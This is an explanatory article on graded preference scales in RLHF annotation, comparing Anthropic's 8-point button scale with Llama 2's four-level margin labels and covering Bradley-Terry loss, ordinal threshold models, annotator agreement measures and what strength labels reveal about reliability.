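# Scales for pairwise preference labels: the 1-to-8 scale, the 1-to-4 margin scale and what they show about annotator judgement

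## What is a graded preference label, and what is it used for?

A graded preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a person, called the annotator, thinks is better, and by how much. Developers collect these labels to train chat assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that adjusts a language model towards responses people prefer. The annotator's choice of response is the direction of the preference, and their answer to "how much better?" is the strength label. A graded scale captures both in one set of ordered answers, for example from "A is much better" through "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" to "B is much better". Researchers often call the result ordinal feedback, which the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines as a binary choice plus a statement of its strength. Two well-known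 examples are the 8-point scale in Anthropic's 2022 assistant work and the four-level rating that Meta turned into a training signal for its Llama 2 models in 2023.

### From two responses to a trained assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the standard recipe to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. The recipe starts with a language model that developers have already trained to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Its output is partly random, so developers can run the same prompt twice to get two different responses to compare. They can also take the two responses from different models.

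The annotator then compares the two responses. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected these comparisons. A crowdworker typed a message into a chat window, saw two responses, picked the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation. Each turn produced another comparison, about four per conversation. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 from sessions in which crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.

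Annotators compare responses instead of writing good ones for the model to copy, partly because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book. Comparisons also work where there is no correct answer for a program to check, as there is for a sum. For example, annotators can judge which of two explanations is clearer or has a kinder tone, though nobody has a formula for either quality.

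The last stage of training requires judging far more responses than annotators could read, so the developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score the responses instead. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single numerical score for a response to a prompt. It is trained on pairs of responses, but afterwards it scores each response separately.

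Finally, the assistant itself goes through reinforcement learning. It generates responses to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from drifting too far from where it started. In the basic form of the update, as Lambert describes it, the algorithm takes the parameter change that would make a response more likely and multiplies it by a number for how good that response was. Because the size of the scores matters as well as their order, two reward models can rank every pair identically and still train different assistants if one puts a wide gap between two responses where the other puts a narrow one. If strength labels help the reward model get these gaps right, the benefit should show up at this stage.

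Some developers skip the reward model and train the assistant directly on the preference pairs, using a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which requires the same labels.

### Comparing two responses and rating each one

A graded comparison is easy to confuse with a rating because annotators often record both as a single digit. A 4 on a 1-to-5 rating scale means that the annotator thinks one response is pretty good, while a 4 on an 8-point comparison scale means that the annotator slightly prefers the first of two responses, both of which may be terrible.

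Cattelan (2012) notes in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, a review of the statistics, that two people can give identical preferences even if one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. This limitation arises because comparisons have no zero point. But comparisons allow finer distinctions than categories do, because a person who would put two items in the same category can often still say which is better.

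In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators first rated each of two AI responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and other qualities, then compared the two on a graded scale. When both responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Overall, the graded preference correlated closely with the difference in ratings, at 0.90. Some of that correlation may come from the set-up, since an annotator who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 will probably not call them nearly equal.

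Wang and colleagues also stored their labels as the numbers −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, where the sign gives the direction of the preference and the size gives its strength.

### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

To learn from comparisons, a reward model needs some rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which Zermelo had proposed independently in 1929. It gives each item a hidden positive worth *p* and assumes that

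P(A preferred to B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B).

An item with three times the worth of its rival wins three comparisons in four. If we write each worth as *p* = e^*r*, where *r* is the score of the response, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores counts, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one is the reward gap, and the training loss for one comparison is

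loss = −log σ(reward gap).

If the reward model scores the preferred response at 2.5 and the rejected one at 1.5, the gap is 1. The model then predicts a 73% chance that an annotator would choose the preferred response, and the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31.

| Reward gap | Predicted chance of the annotator's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
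| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Training lowers the loss by widening the gap, and it pushes hardest where the reward model has the order wrong. Training on a single comparison would keep widening the gap, because the loss never quite reaches zero. When annotators disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer response A and 27 prefer B, that gap is log(73/27), which is almost exactly 1.

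A reward model trained only on which response people preferred still learns score gaps of different sizes, because people agree more often about some pairs than about others. Few pairs get a hundred labels, so the model has to pool what it learns across similar pairs, which it can do fairly well. Bai and colleagues checked how often their reward models picked the response that crowdworkers preferred, at each size of gap, and compared the results with the Bradley-Terry prediction. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction very closely, and models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. None of these models was trained on strength labels. The case for collecting such labels therefore has to be that they help a model learn the gaps faster or more accurately, or that they help where the direction of preference alone falls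 short.

### What binarising does

The loss above has no term for the strength of a preference, so practitioners usually binarise the label, keeping its direction and discarding its strength. Lambert calls this the most common practice, and says in his lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that almost everyone does it.

On an 8-point scale where 1 means that A is far better, 8 means that B is far better, and there is no option for "equal", binarising turns labels 1 to 4 into "A" and 5 to 8 into "B". Labels 1 and 4 become identical despite being three steps apart, while 4 and 5 become opposites even though both come from annotators who saw hardly any difference. The plain loss then gives a 4 or a 5 as much weight as a label from an annotator who was certain.

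Bai and colleagues used preference strength only to filter their data. They left out comparisons in which the crowdworker had chosen the weakest strength available, then treated the rest as binary and equally weighted. The Llama 2 developers went further and used strength in the loss itself, where they subtracted a margin that depended on the strength label from the difference between the two responses' rewards.

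### How a perceived difference becomes a label

Statisticians use a simple model, which Cattelan traces to work by Agresti in 1992, to describe how an annotator chooses between "slightly better" and "much better". In this model, the two responses differ by some true amount, but the annotator perceives that difference with noise, so the same pair can look closer or further apart on another day. Thresholds divide the range of possible differences into intervals, one for each answer on the scale. The annotator gives the answer whose interval contains the perceived difference.

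In symbols, with scores r_A and r_B, thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … and answers numbered from "B much better" upwards,

P(answer is h or lower) = σ(τ_h − (r_A − r_B)).

If the scale treats A and B alike, the thresholds are symmetric around zero, and when the number of answers is even, the middle threshold is zero. With two answers, that is the only threshold, and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) lists Bradley-Terry as a special case of this larger family, alongside a version with four outcomes.

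In an invented example with four possible answers, the true difference between two responses is 1 in favour of A. One annotator has thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. Another sees the responses the same way but needs a larger difference before answering "much", with thresholds at −2, 0 and 2.

| Answer | Thresholds −1, 0, 1 | Thresholds −2, 0, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 50% | 27% |
| A slightly better | 23% | 46% |
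| B slightly better | 15% | 22% |
| B much better | 12% | 5% |

Both annotators prefer A 73% of the time, as Bradley-Terry predicts for a gap of 1, but the first calls A "much better" nearly twice as often as the second. A strength label therefore depends on both what the annotator perceived and where that annotator sets the thresholds between labels, while in this example the direction depends only on perception. Real annotators do differ in how they use a scale. Cattelan cites research by Böckenholt and Dillon, who noted that some people use only part of a scale. Their models allow different groups of people to have different thresholds.

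*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to reward models. The reward gap replaces the true difference, and a good reward model has to produce a gap with the right sign and size.

### Measuring whether annotators agree

The simplest test of a label is to give the same pair to two annotators and check whether they agree. Percentage agreement is how often they do. Bai and colleagues report average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and describe this as poor. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so 63% is weaker agreement than it sounds.

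Kappa corrects for this by measuring how far annotators get from chance agreement (0) towards perfect agreement (1). It is negative if they agree less often than they would by chance. If chance agreement is 50%, an agreement of 63% is 13 percentage points above chance out of a possible 50, so kappa is 0.26.

On a graded scale, plain kappa is too strict, since it treats "better" against "much better" as just as bad as "A much better" against "B much better". Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones:

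weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance).

With linear weights, a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement, and with quadratic weights it counts four times as much. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives a medical example in which two experts sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. The experts agreed on 23 of them, or 69.7%, and were never more than one category apart. Unweighted kappa for these data is 0.55, linear kappa is 0.66 and quadratic kappa is 0.77. These values differ only because of the weights, so a kappa means little unless we know which weights were used.

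On a scale without a tie, "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" are neighbours, so weighted kappa gives a switch between them the same small penalty as a switch between "better" and "much better". But after binarising, only the first switch reverses the preference. Wang and colleagues found a quadratic kappa of 0.489 on their raw labels and took it as a sign that annotators find it hard to agree on direction and strength. We can't determine from that number alone which of the two caused more of the disagreement.

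### Is the second question worth asking?

Researchers disagree about what strength labels add. Afsharrad and colleagues argue that graded labels contain substantially more signal than binary ones and that current training methods largely waste it. *When Less Is More* (2025) argues that binary feedback can do better than graded comparisons for recovering the true ranking of a set of items. Both could be right, since a strength label might carry real information and still add enough noise to do harm. Any team that collects preferences has to decide whether annotators' answers to "how much better?" are reliable enough, and give the reward model enough information beyond the direction of the preference, to be worth asking for.

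## What did the 1-to-8 and 1-to-4 scales ask annotators to do?

The 1-to-8 scale is no finer than the 1-to-4 scale, because both allow eight possible outcomes for each comparison. Anthropic's eight positions cover both directions of preference, while Meta's four levels cover only its strength because the annotator states the direction separately. The two projects differ in how they posed the question to annotators, and even more in what they did with the answers.

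### Anthropic's row of buttons

Anthropic's crowdworkers compared responses A and B by clicking one of a row of buttons to show which response they preferred and how strongly. Lambert describes this as an 8-point scale, with 1 at the A end and 8 at the B end.

The crowdworkers themselves seem to have chosen among A and B buttons of different sizes. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier version of the interface and links to the contractor instructions, which the GitHub user jareddk posted with *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. In those instructions, Anthropic told contractors to click "a smaller A or B button" if the responses seemed about the same or they were unsure which to pick. The longer instructions that Bai and colleagues reproduce place the small A and small B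 in the middle of the row. Anthropic identified the buttons by letter and size, without phrases such as "slightly better", so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves how strong a preference a medium-sized A expressed.

Anthropic asked crowdworkers to consider whether a response was a thoughtful and honest attempt to help, to check facts where they could, and never to reward a false claim. It otherwise mostly left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to their intuition. In the sessions meant to provoke bad behaviour, a strong choice of A meant that A was much more harmful, so anyone using these labels to train a model to be harmless must reverse them first.

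The interface may have had no "equal" button because the conversation had to continue from one of the two responses, even when they were equally good. In a later phase, some crowdworkers could edit a response instead of choosing one. The interface then stored the edited version as better than the original, though nobody had rated how much better it was. The researchers estimated that this affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

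Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of their data. They chose which crowdworkers to keep mainly by the quality of their conversations, on the theory that people who wrote well would also judge well. They also tried having crowdworkers review each other's comparisons, but people who discussed difficult topics tended to get low agreement scores because the responses were harder to compare. With so few people producing most of the data, their individual habits could strongly affect how often each button size appears.

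### Anthropic's rule for the weakest label

Bai and colleagues left out the weakest comparisons, labelled 4 and 5 in Lambert's numbering. Labels 1 to 3 became "A is better", and labels 6 to 8 became "B is better". The three resulting datasets contain about 162,000 comparisons.

The scale had no official option for a tie, but the two small middle buttons largely served as one by letting crowdworkers opt out of choosing a preferred response. Anthropic told them to use these buttons when the responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems, to avoid teaching the model bad behaviour. For example, if both responses gave invented web addresses, a crowdworker could click a small button, and neither response would enter the training data as the preferred one.

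The rule also discards useful information. Pairs of good responses that are nearly equal in quality train a reward model to give them similar scores. Without such pairs, the model learns mainly from comparisons in which an annotator saw a clear difference. The rule also limits what we can conclude from the close match between Anthropic's helpfulness models and the Bradley-Terry prediction, because the researchers had already removed the weakest preferences from both the training and test data.

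*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI's earlier paper on summarising Reddit posts and news articles, reports that low-confidence labels improved reward model accuracy less than high-confidence ones, but that including them was better than leaving them out. Anthropic may still have been right to drop its weakest labels, because they may have contained less information than OpenAI's. OpenAI set its cut-off for low confidence separately for each annotator, while Anthropic had told its crowdworkers to use the weakest buttons when neither option was better.

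### Llama 2's two questions

In Meta's *Llama 2* paper (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an annotator wrote a prompt, received two responses and had to choose the better one. The annotator also rated how much better it was, as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The researchers generated the two responses with different variants of the model and varied how random the output was, to make the responses more diverse.

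Annotators judged helpfulness and safety in separate tasks with separate guidelines. In the safety task, they also recorded whether each response was safe. In 18% of the safety data the preferred response was safe and the other was not, in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. Touvron and colleagues excluded any comparison in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that safer responses should also be better. They kept comparisons with the weakest preferences, whereas Anthropic removed those in which the crowdworker only weakly preferred one response.

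The annotators delivered their comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. In total they made 1,418,091, almost nine times as many as in Anthropic's three datasets. The responses averaged 234 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 88 in Anthropic's helpfulness data, so annotators had more text to weigh when deciding how much better one response was.

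Over the weeks, the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels rose dramatically and the share of "significantly better" labels fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the models: as Llama 2 improved, annotators more often had to choose between two equally good responses. That is plausible, but Meta also brought in more annotators over the same period and asked them to move from simple prompts to more complex ones. Either change could have affected how people used the four answers. The shift affects much of the final dataset, because the last three batches supplied 45% of all the comparisons.

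### Converting one scale into the other

Four levels of strength for each of two possible winners make 4 × 2 = 8 outcomes. The table matches them by their order.

| Position | Anthropic's button | Llama 2's two answers | In Anthropic's training data | In Llama 2's training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest A | A, significantly better | A preferred | A preferred, largest margin |
| 2 | Second-largest A | A, better | A preferred | A preferred, medium margin |
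| 3 | Third-largest A | A, slightly better | A preferred | A preferred, small margin |
| 4 | Smallest A | A, negligibly better / unsure | Absent | A preferred, no margin |
| 5 | Smallest B | B, negligibly better / unsure | Absent | B preferred, no margin |
| 6 | Third-largest B | B, slightly better | B preferred | B preferred, small margin |
| 7 | Second-largest B | B, better | B preferred | B preferred, medium margin |
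| 8 | Largest B | B, significantly better | B preferred | B preferred, largest margin |

An answer with eight possible outcomes can hold at most three bits of information, one for which response is preferred and two for how strongly. Both scales can record the same distinctions. Binarising the answer leaves at most one bit.

The conversion preserves the order of the labels but not their meaning. Anthropic's third-largest A and Meta's "slightly better" are both one step above the weakest answer, but annotators might not use them for the same pairs. A team that merged strength labels from two such projects would need some pairs labelled on both scales to check whether the labels match.

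Splitting the question in two may also change the answers. On Anthropic's row, the smallest A sits next to the smallest B, so a crowdworker who sees no difference can aim for the middle and click either one. Meta's annotator must name a winner outright. This might make people compare the responses more carefully, or it might tempt them to overstate their preference to justify the choice. Each project used only one format, with different responses and different people, so we can't tell from their data which effect is stronger.

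The lowest level of Meta's scale causes more trouble than the number of steps, because "negligibly better / unsure" covers two different states of mind. An annotator comparing two recipes that are identical apart from a typo can be certain which is better and that it hardly matters. If two responses contradict each other about a tax rule the annotator doesn't know, the difference in quality may be enormous, but the honest answer is "unsure". Both pairs get the same label on Meta's scale. Anthropic's small buttons had the same problem, and they also covered pairs in which both responses were bad.

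Both projects combined these cases, but Anthropic then removed them all, while Meta kept them with a margin of zero, which makes each one an ordinary binary comparison. An annotator's guess about the tax rule would therefore be dropped from Anthropic's data but count as a real preference in Meta's.

### Other scales in use

OpenAI's summarisation project instead asked annotators how confident they were that one of two summaries was better, using a 9-point scale. Before comparing the summaries, annotators wrote down what they took each one to mean without seeing the original post, which helped to expose ambiguous wording. They could also express indifference. The neutral midpoint leaves four levels on each side, the same number as Anthropic and Meta used.

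In the recipe example, an annotator who is sure that the version without the typo is better should choose a rating near one end of OpenAI's scale, which measures confidence, but near the weakest end of Meta's, which measures strength of preference. A 9-point confidence label is therefore not a strength label with an extra option, even though both record a direction and a degree.

OpenAI's researchers also allowed for annotators who used the scale differently. For each annotator, they looked for the confidence level above which that person's labels should agree with the researchers' own 80% of the time. That level might be a mild preference for one annotator and a strong one for another. They used these cut-offs to select the more reliable labels for choosing between reward models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, they describe doing some of the comparisons themselves to provide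 the overlap this method needs. Most comparisons had only one annotator, though each annotator got about 10–20% of their questions from a shared pool.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset gave annotators six graded options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for "equal". Wang and colleagues took the forced choice from Anthropic and Meta because they wanted to stop annotators avoiding a decision and make them look closely at small differences. They also added a seventh option, "Neither response is valid", for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless. Anthropic's crowdworkers had to use the weakest preference for such pairs. NVIDIA's annotators also wrote a justification for each choice.

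The data company Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, gave each comparison to three to five people. Wang and colleagues then combined the answers, using their codes from −3 to 3:

1. They took the three most similar answers, so that one unusual annotator would not distort the result.
2. If those three were more than two points apart, they discarded the comparison. For answers of −3, −1, 2 and 3, the three closest are −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so the comparison goes. This removed 10% of comparisons.
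3. Otherwise they averaged the three answers and rounded to the nearest whole number. Answers of −1, −1 and 1 average −0.33, which rounds to 0.
4. They discarded every comparison with a final value of 0, which was 22% of the total.

Annotators could not choose "equal", but averaging their labels produced that result for more than a fifth of comparisons. The final dataset had 7,118 pairs. Quadratic kappa rose from 0.489 on the raw labels to 0.878 after all the filtering. Removing comparisons on which people disagree is bound to raise agreement, so the increase doesn't mean that individual annotators became more consistent.

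Using several annotators has an advantage over Anthropic's rule. If three people independently say that response 1 is slightly better, the preference is weak but probably genuine, and the filter keeps it. When a single crowdworker clicks the smallest A, there is no way to tell whether they saw a small difference or guessed. But using several annotators requires at least three times as many judgements for each comparison.

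NVIDIA followed this dataset with HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, and Lambert describes the HelpSteer series as the largest recent set of human preference data released for models. He also gives a textbook example of a 5-point scale with a tie in the middle. The table includes this scale to show how much an odd number of options can change. It has two levels of strength on each side, half as many as the Anthropic and Meta scales, but it lets annotators say that neither response is better.

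| Scale | What the annotator reports | Levels per side | Way to avoid a clear preference | What the developers did with the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 9 points | Confidence that one summary is better | 4 | Indifference | Selected reliable labels for choosing reward models |
| Bai and colleagues, 8 points | Preference, by size of letter | 4 | Smallest A or B | Dropped the weakest level, then binarised |
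| Touvron and colleagues, 4 levels after a choice | How much better the chosen response is | 4 | "Negligibly better / unsure" | Set training margins |
| Wang and colleagues, 6 graded options | How much better one response is | 3 | "Neither response is valid" | Averaged it, then tested it in several training losses |
| Lambert, 5-point example | Which response is better, and whether strongly | 2 | Tie | Textbook example only |

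Whether annotators should have a tie option is a separate dispute. The number of points in a scale's name has little bearing on it, since every real project in the table gave its annotators some way to signal that a comparison was of little value.

### Strength labels and differences between ratings

For Llama 2's training labels, Meta's annotators compared two responses directly and chose one of the four phrases. Lambert's textbook illustrates the margin as the difference between separate ratings of the two responses, but annotators gave no such ratings when they made these labels. Touvron and colleagues did collect ratings of individual responses on a 7-point scale, but they used them to test whether the finished reward models gave higher scores to better responses.

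A team that already has ratings may not get good strength labels by subtracting one rating from another. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues turned rating differences into preferences and found the results comparatively poor for training Bradley-Terry models. They suspect that people approach the task with different expectations when they rate responses one at a time. Subtraction also loses any preference between two responses with the same rating.

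## What does a strength label reveal about the annotator's judgement?

A strength label is a fairly good guide to whether another person, or the same person a few days later, would make the same choice. It is a less reliable guide to how far apart the two responses are in quality, partly because "how much better?" can mean several things and the usual wording doesn't specify which one the annotator should judge.

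### What "much better" can mean

An annotator who calls a response "much better" may mean that the difference in quality is large, that they are confident about which response is better, or that the difference matters a lot to the person who asked. These are often all true at once, but not always.

| Pair of responses | Size of the difference | Annotator's confidence | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
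| The same recipe twice, once with a typo | Small | High | Low |
| A limerick that rhymes and one that doesn't | Large | High | Low |
| Two contradictory answers about a tax rule the annotator doesn't know | Unknown, possibly large | Low | High |
| Sound medical advice and dangerous medical advice | Large | High | High |

An annotator who grades confidence would give the recipe pair the strongest label, while one who grades the size of the difference would give it the weakest. An annotator who grades importance would label the limericks differently from both, though all three would be following their instructions.

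Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, use a similar contrast to criticise the Bradley-Terry model. Nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate health information over dangerous errors. Bradley-Terry infers the reward gap from how often people make a choice, so it treats the two improvements as equally large.

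To measure importance directly, one study asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Five annotators supplied more than 25,000 of these judgements and said that the extra question made each pair take roughly 6–10% longer. One improvement they valued highly replaced a bare spreadsheet error message with a full answer about data structures. Another, which they valued at almost nothing, replaced an acceptable explanation of "nuclear family" with a slightly more formal one. Money has the advantage that $5 is five times $1, whereas nobody can say how many "slightly betters" make a "significantly better". But the annotators didn't actually pay, and the data structures example doesn't isolate importance, because the difference between the responses was also large and obvious.

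Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on these payments and another on choices alone. The model trained on payments predicted payments for new pairs with 56% less squared error. This suggests the amounts contain information that the choices lack, though some of the improvement may come from learning the right units.

Strength can also mean how lopsided the vote would be if many people compared the same two responses. To estimate this, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked annotators to guess how ten people would split. Someone who loves summer might find "Summer" a much better answer than "Fall" to a question about the best season, but still guess that ten people would divide evenly.

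Annotators often disagree about which response is better even when one of them has a strong preference. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs in which annotators marked their preferred response as slightly or significantly better. In about 39% of the pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them marked their choice as significantly better.

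### Why "unsure" needs its own answer

The recipe pair and the tax pair both get Meta's weakest label, "negligibly better / unsure", because that label can mean either a small difference or low confidence.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) has the same problem in its confidence scale. People and an AI judge decided which of two stories was more similar to a reference story and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that both stories were equally similar. A person who was certain that the stories were equally similar would have had to report the lowest confidence. Neither the people nor the AI judge ever used that rating.

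*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) describes a study in which six annotators compared responses to coding prompts, stated an overall preference, and separately reported low, medium or high confidence. With this format, an annotator could prefer one recipe with high confidence and one tax answer with low confidence. These labels still wouldn't distinguish the typo from the dangerous medical advice, because annotators would be confident in their preference in both cases. Recording that distinction requires another question about how large or important the difference between the responses is.

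### How well a reward model predicts each label

Llama 2 provides the most detailed evidence on what the four levels meant in practice. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch of annotations and checked how often their finished reward models gave the higher score to the response the annotator had preferred. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The table below gives the accuracy for each label and the reward gap it would imply under the Bradley-Terry model.

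| Annotator's label | Helpfulness model on helpfulness pairs | Implied gap | Safety model on safety pairs | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 1.43 | 94.3% | 2.81 |
| Better | 67.5% | 0.73 | 76.3% | 1.17 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.44 | 65.7% | 0.65 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 0.19 | 55.3% | 0.21 |

The models predicted the annotator's choice more accurately when the label was stronger. At the weakest level, they did little better than guessing. The helpfulness model's overall accuracy was 63.2%, below the unweighted average of its accuracies at the four levels, so the test pairs were skewed towards weaker labels.

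A version of the helpfulness model trained without margins still went from 79.1% accuracy on the strongest label to 54.5% on the weakest. Meta's use of larger margins for stronger labels might have taught the model to do well on those pairs, but it therefore can't explain much of the pattern. Touvron and colleagues also say that annotators agreed more often on distinct pairs than on similar ones. They don't give figures, but this suggests that strong labels were more predictable for people as well as for the model.

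### From accuracy to reward gaps

The implied gaps come from running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards:

implied gap = log(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)).

For "significantly better" in the helpfulness data, this is log(0.807 / 0.193), or about 1.43. The steps between levels, from the weakest label up, are 0.25, 0.29 and 0.70. The last step is bigger than the other two combined, so numbering the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 would wrongly make the levels look evenly spaced.

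The same phrase also corresponds to different gaps in the two tasks. "Significantly better" corresponds to a gap of 1.43 for helpfulness and 2.81 for safety, while the gap for the weakest label is almost the same in both. Some safety comparisons are between a safe response and an unsafe one, and these may be easier to judge than which of two explanations is more helpful. Meta had also removed every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. A good safety model would probably have mispredicted many of those labels, so removing them made the strong labels look more predictable.

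This calculation is rough and relies on an imperfect reward model. When the model scores a pair wrongly, accuracy drops for reasons unrelated to the annotator, so the real gaps are probably larger than these. Each label also covers pairs with many different gaps, which a single number doesn't show.

The same pattern could also appear even if all the pairs were equally far apart. In the invented example used earlier to illustrate thresholds, the true difference is 1 in favour of A and the annotator's thresholds are −1, 0 and 1. This annotator answers "A much better" 50% of the time and "B much better" 12% of the time, so about 81% of their "much better" answers favour A. They answer "A slightly better" 23% of the time and "B slightly better" 15% of the time, so about 61% of their "slightly better" answers favour A.

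Those figures are almost identical to Meta's results for "significantly better" and "slightly better", but here there is only one pair with one true difference. The pattern comes entirely from noise in how the annotator perceives that pair on different occasions. A strong label is more trustworthy because, when A is really better, only a large error would lead the annotator to choose "B much better", while a modest one could lead them to choose "B slightly better".

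Some pairs of responses differ in quality more than others, so Meta's results probably reflect both real differences and noise, though we can't determine from them how much of each. They more clearly support using strength as a sign that the direction of the preference is reliable than using it to set any particular reward gap.

### Would the annotator choose the same response again?

Asking the same person to judge a pair twice tests reliability without a reward model. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The AI had written one of the answers with access to personal information about them. They chose from "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers.

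When ten people relabelled 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response in 34 of the 46 they had originally labelled "much better" (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 they had labelled "slightly better" (58.6%). The researchers found the weaker labels too inconsistent and tested their reward models only on "much better" pairs. The result is in the same direction as Meta's, but with so few comparisons and people, the difference could easily be chance. Since the scale included "about the same", some of the changes may also have been to a tie rather than to the other response.

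In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) ran a larger test across different people, using NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 preference data. They set aside one annotator's answer for a pair and kept the pair only if the other annotators all preferred the same response. They then averaged the strength of the others' answers and checked whether the annotator they had set aside preferred that response too.

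| Average strength of the other answers (1 = slightly better, 3 = much better) | Answers tested | Missing annotator agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Khorasani and colleagues conclude that stronger labels predict more reproducible choices, but they warn that the perfect scores apply only where the other annotators already agreed. The scores may also call for caution because it is hard to believe that nearly 4,000 human answers contained no disagreements unless someone had already removed them.

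NVIDIA did something similar with HelpSteer2-Preference, discarding pairs whose three closest answers were more than two points apart. If it filtered HelpSteer3 in the same way, two answers of "better" (2 and 2) could never appear with an opposing "slightly better" (−1), because they are three points apart. Two answers of "slightly better" (1 and 1) could, because they are exactly two points from −1. The filter alone would then guarantee perfect agreement on which response is better in the top two strength rows and allow disagreement only in the lowest.

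Khorasani and colleagues also explain why even a clean version of this test couldn't separate the size of a difference from the annotator's confidence. They write the chance of preferring A as

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q),

where *q* is how noisy judgements are for that prompt. A difference of 2 with a noise of 2 gives exactly the same choices as a difference of 1 with a noise of 1. Agreement between annotators depends only on the ratio. A pair can therefore earn reliable "much better" labels because the responses are far apart, or because the prompt makes even a moderate difference easy to see. In their view, the test shows that strength labels carry relevant information, but not that the levels are evenly spaced or that they work as calibrated levels of confidence.

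### Do strength labels follow differences in ratings?

The best sign that annotators grade the size of the difference is the 0.90 correlation in HelpSteer2-Preference between graded preferences and differences in helpfulness ratings. Wang and colleagues found that 58.0% of slight preferences had a rating difference of one point, while 93.4% of strong preferences had a difference of three or four points (four is the maximum on a 1-to-5 scale). If annotators had mainly been grading confidence, we would expect more cases like the recipe, with a strong preference and almost no difference in rating.

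But annotators made the comparison just after giving those ratings, which may have inflated the correlation. The correlation was also calculated from labels that Wang and colleagues had averaged over several people, which removes much of the noise in individual answers. One annotator's strength label would probably follow the ratings less closely. A cleaner test would have one group rate the responses and another group compare them.

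The ratings and preference labels didn't always match. Annotators still preferred one response in 45.5% of equally rated pairs. In 7.4% of pairs, the ratings differed by at least a point but the averaged label showed no preference, which Wang and colleagues attributed to annotators' opposing preferences cancelling out.

Irrelevant factors can also influence a label more when the two responses differ only slightly. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of that imbalance came from the weakest level, where the second response led by 18.5% to 14.8%. Annotators may favour whichever response they read last, especially when little else separates the two. The second responses may also have been slightly better, since they received higher ratings slightly more often.

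### Labels depend on which responses are on offer

An annotator grades each response relative to the other one in the pair. The same decent answer may be "significantly better" than one that misses the point of the question and "negligibly better" than another decent answer. The overall mix of labels therefore depends on the responses as much as on the annotators.

Touvron and colleagues attribute the growing share of weak labels over Llama 2's 14 batches to improvement in the models. Better responses aren't necessarily closer in quality, since both could improve by the same amount. But early models probably failed outright more often, and when only one response in a pair fails, the other is easy to label "significantly better". Such pairs become rarer as models fail less often.

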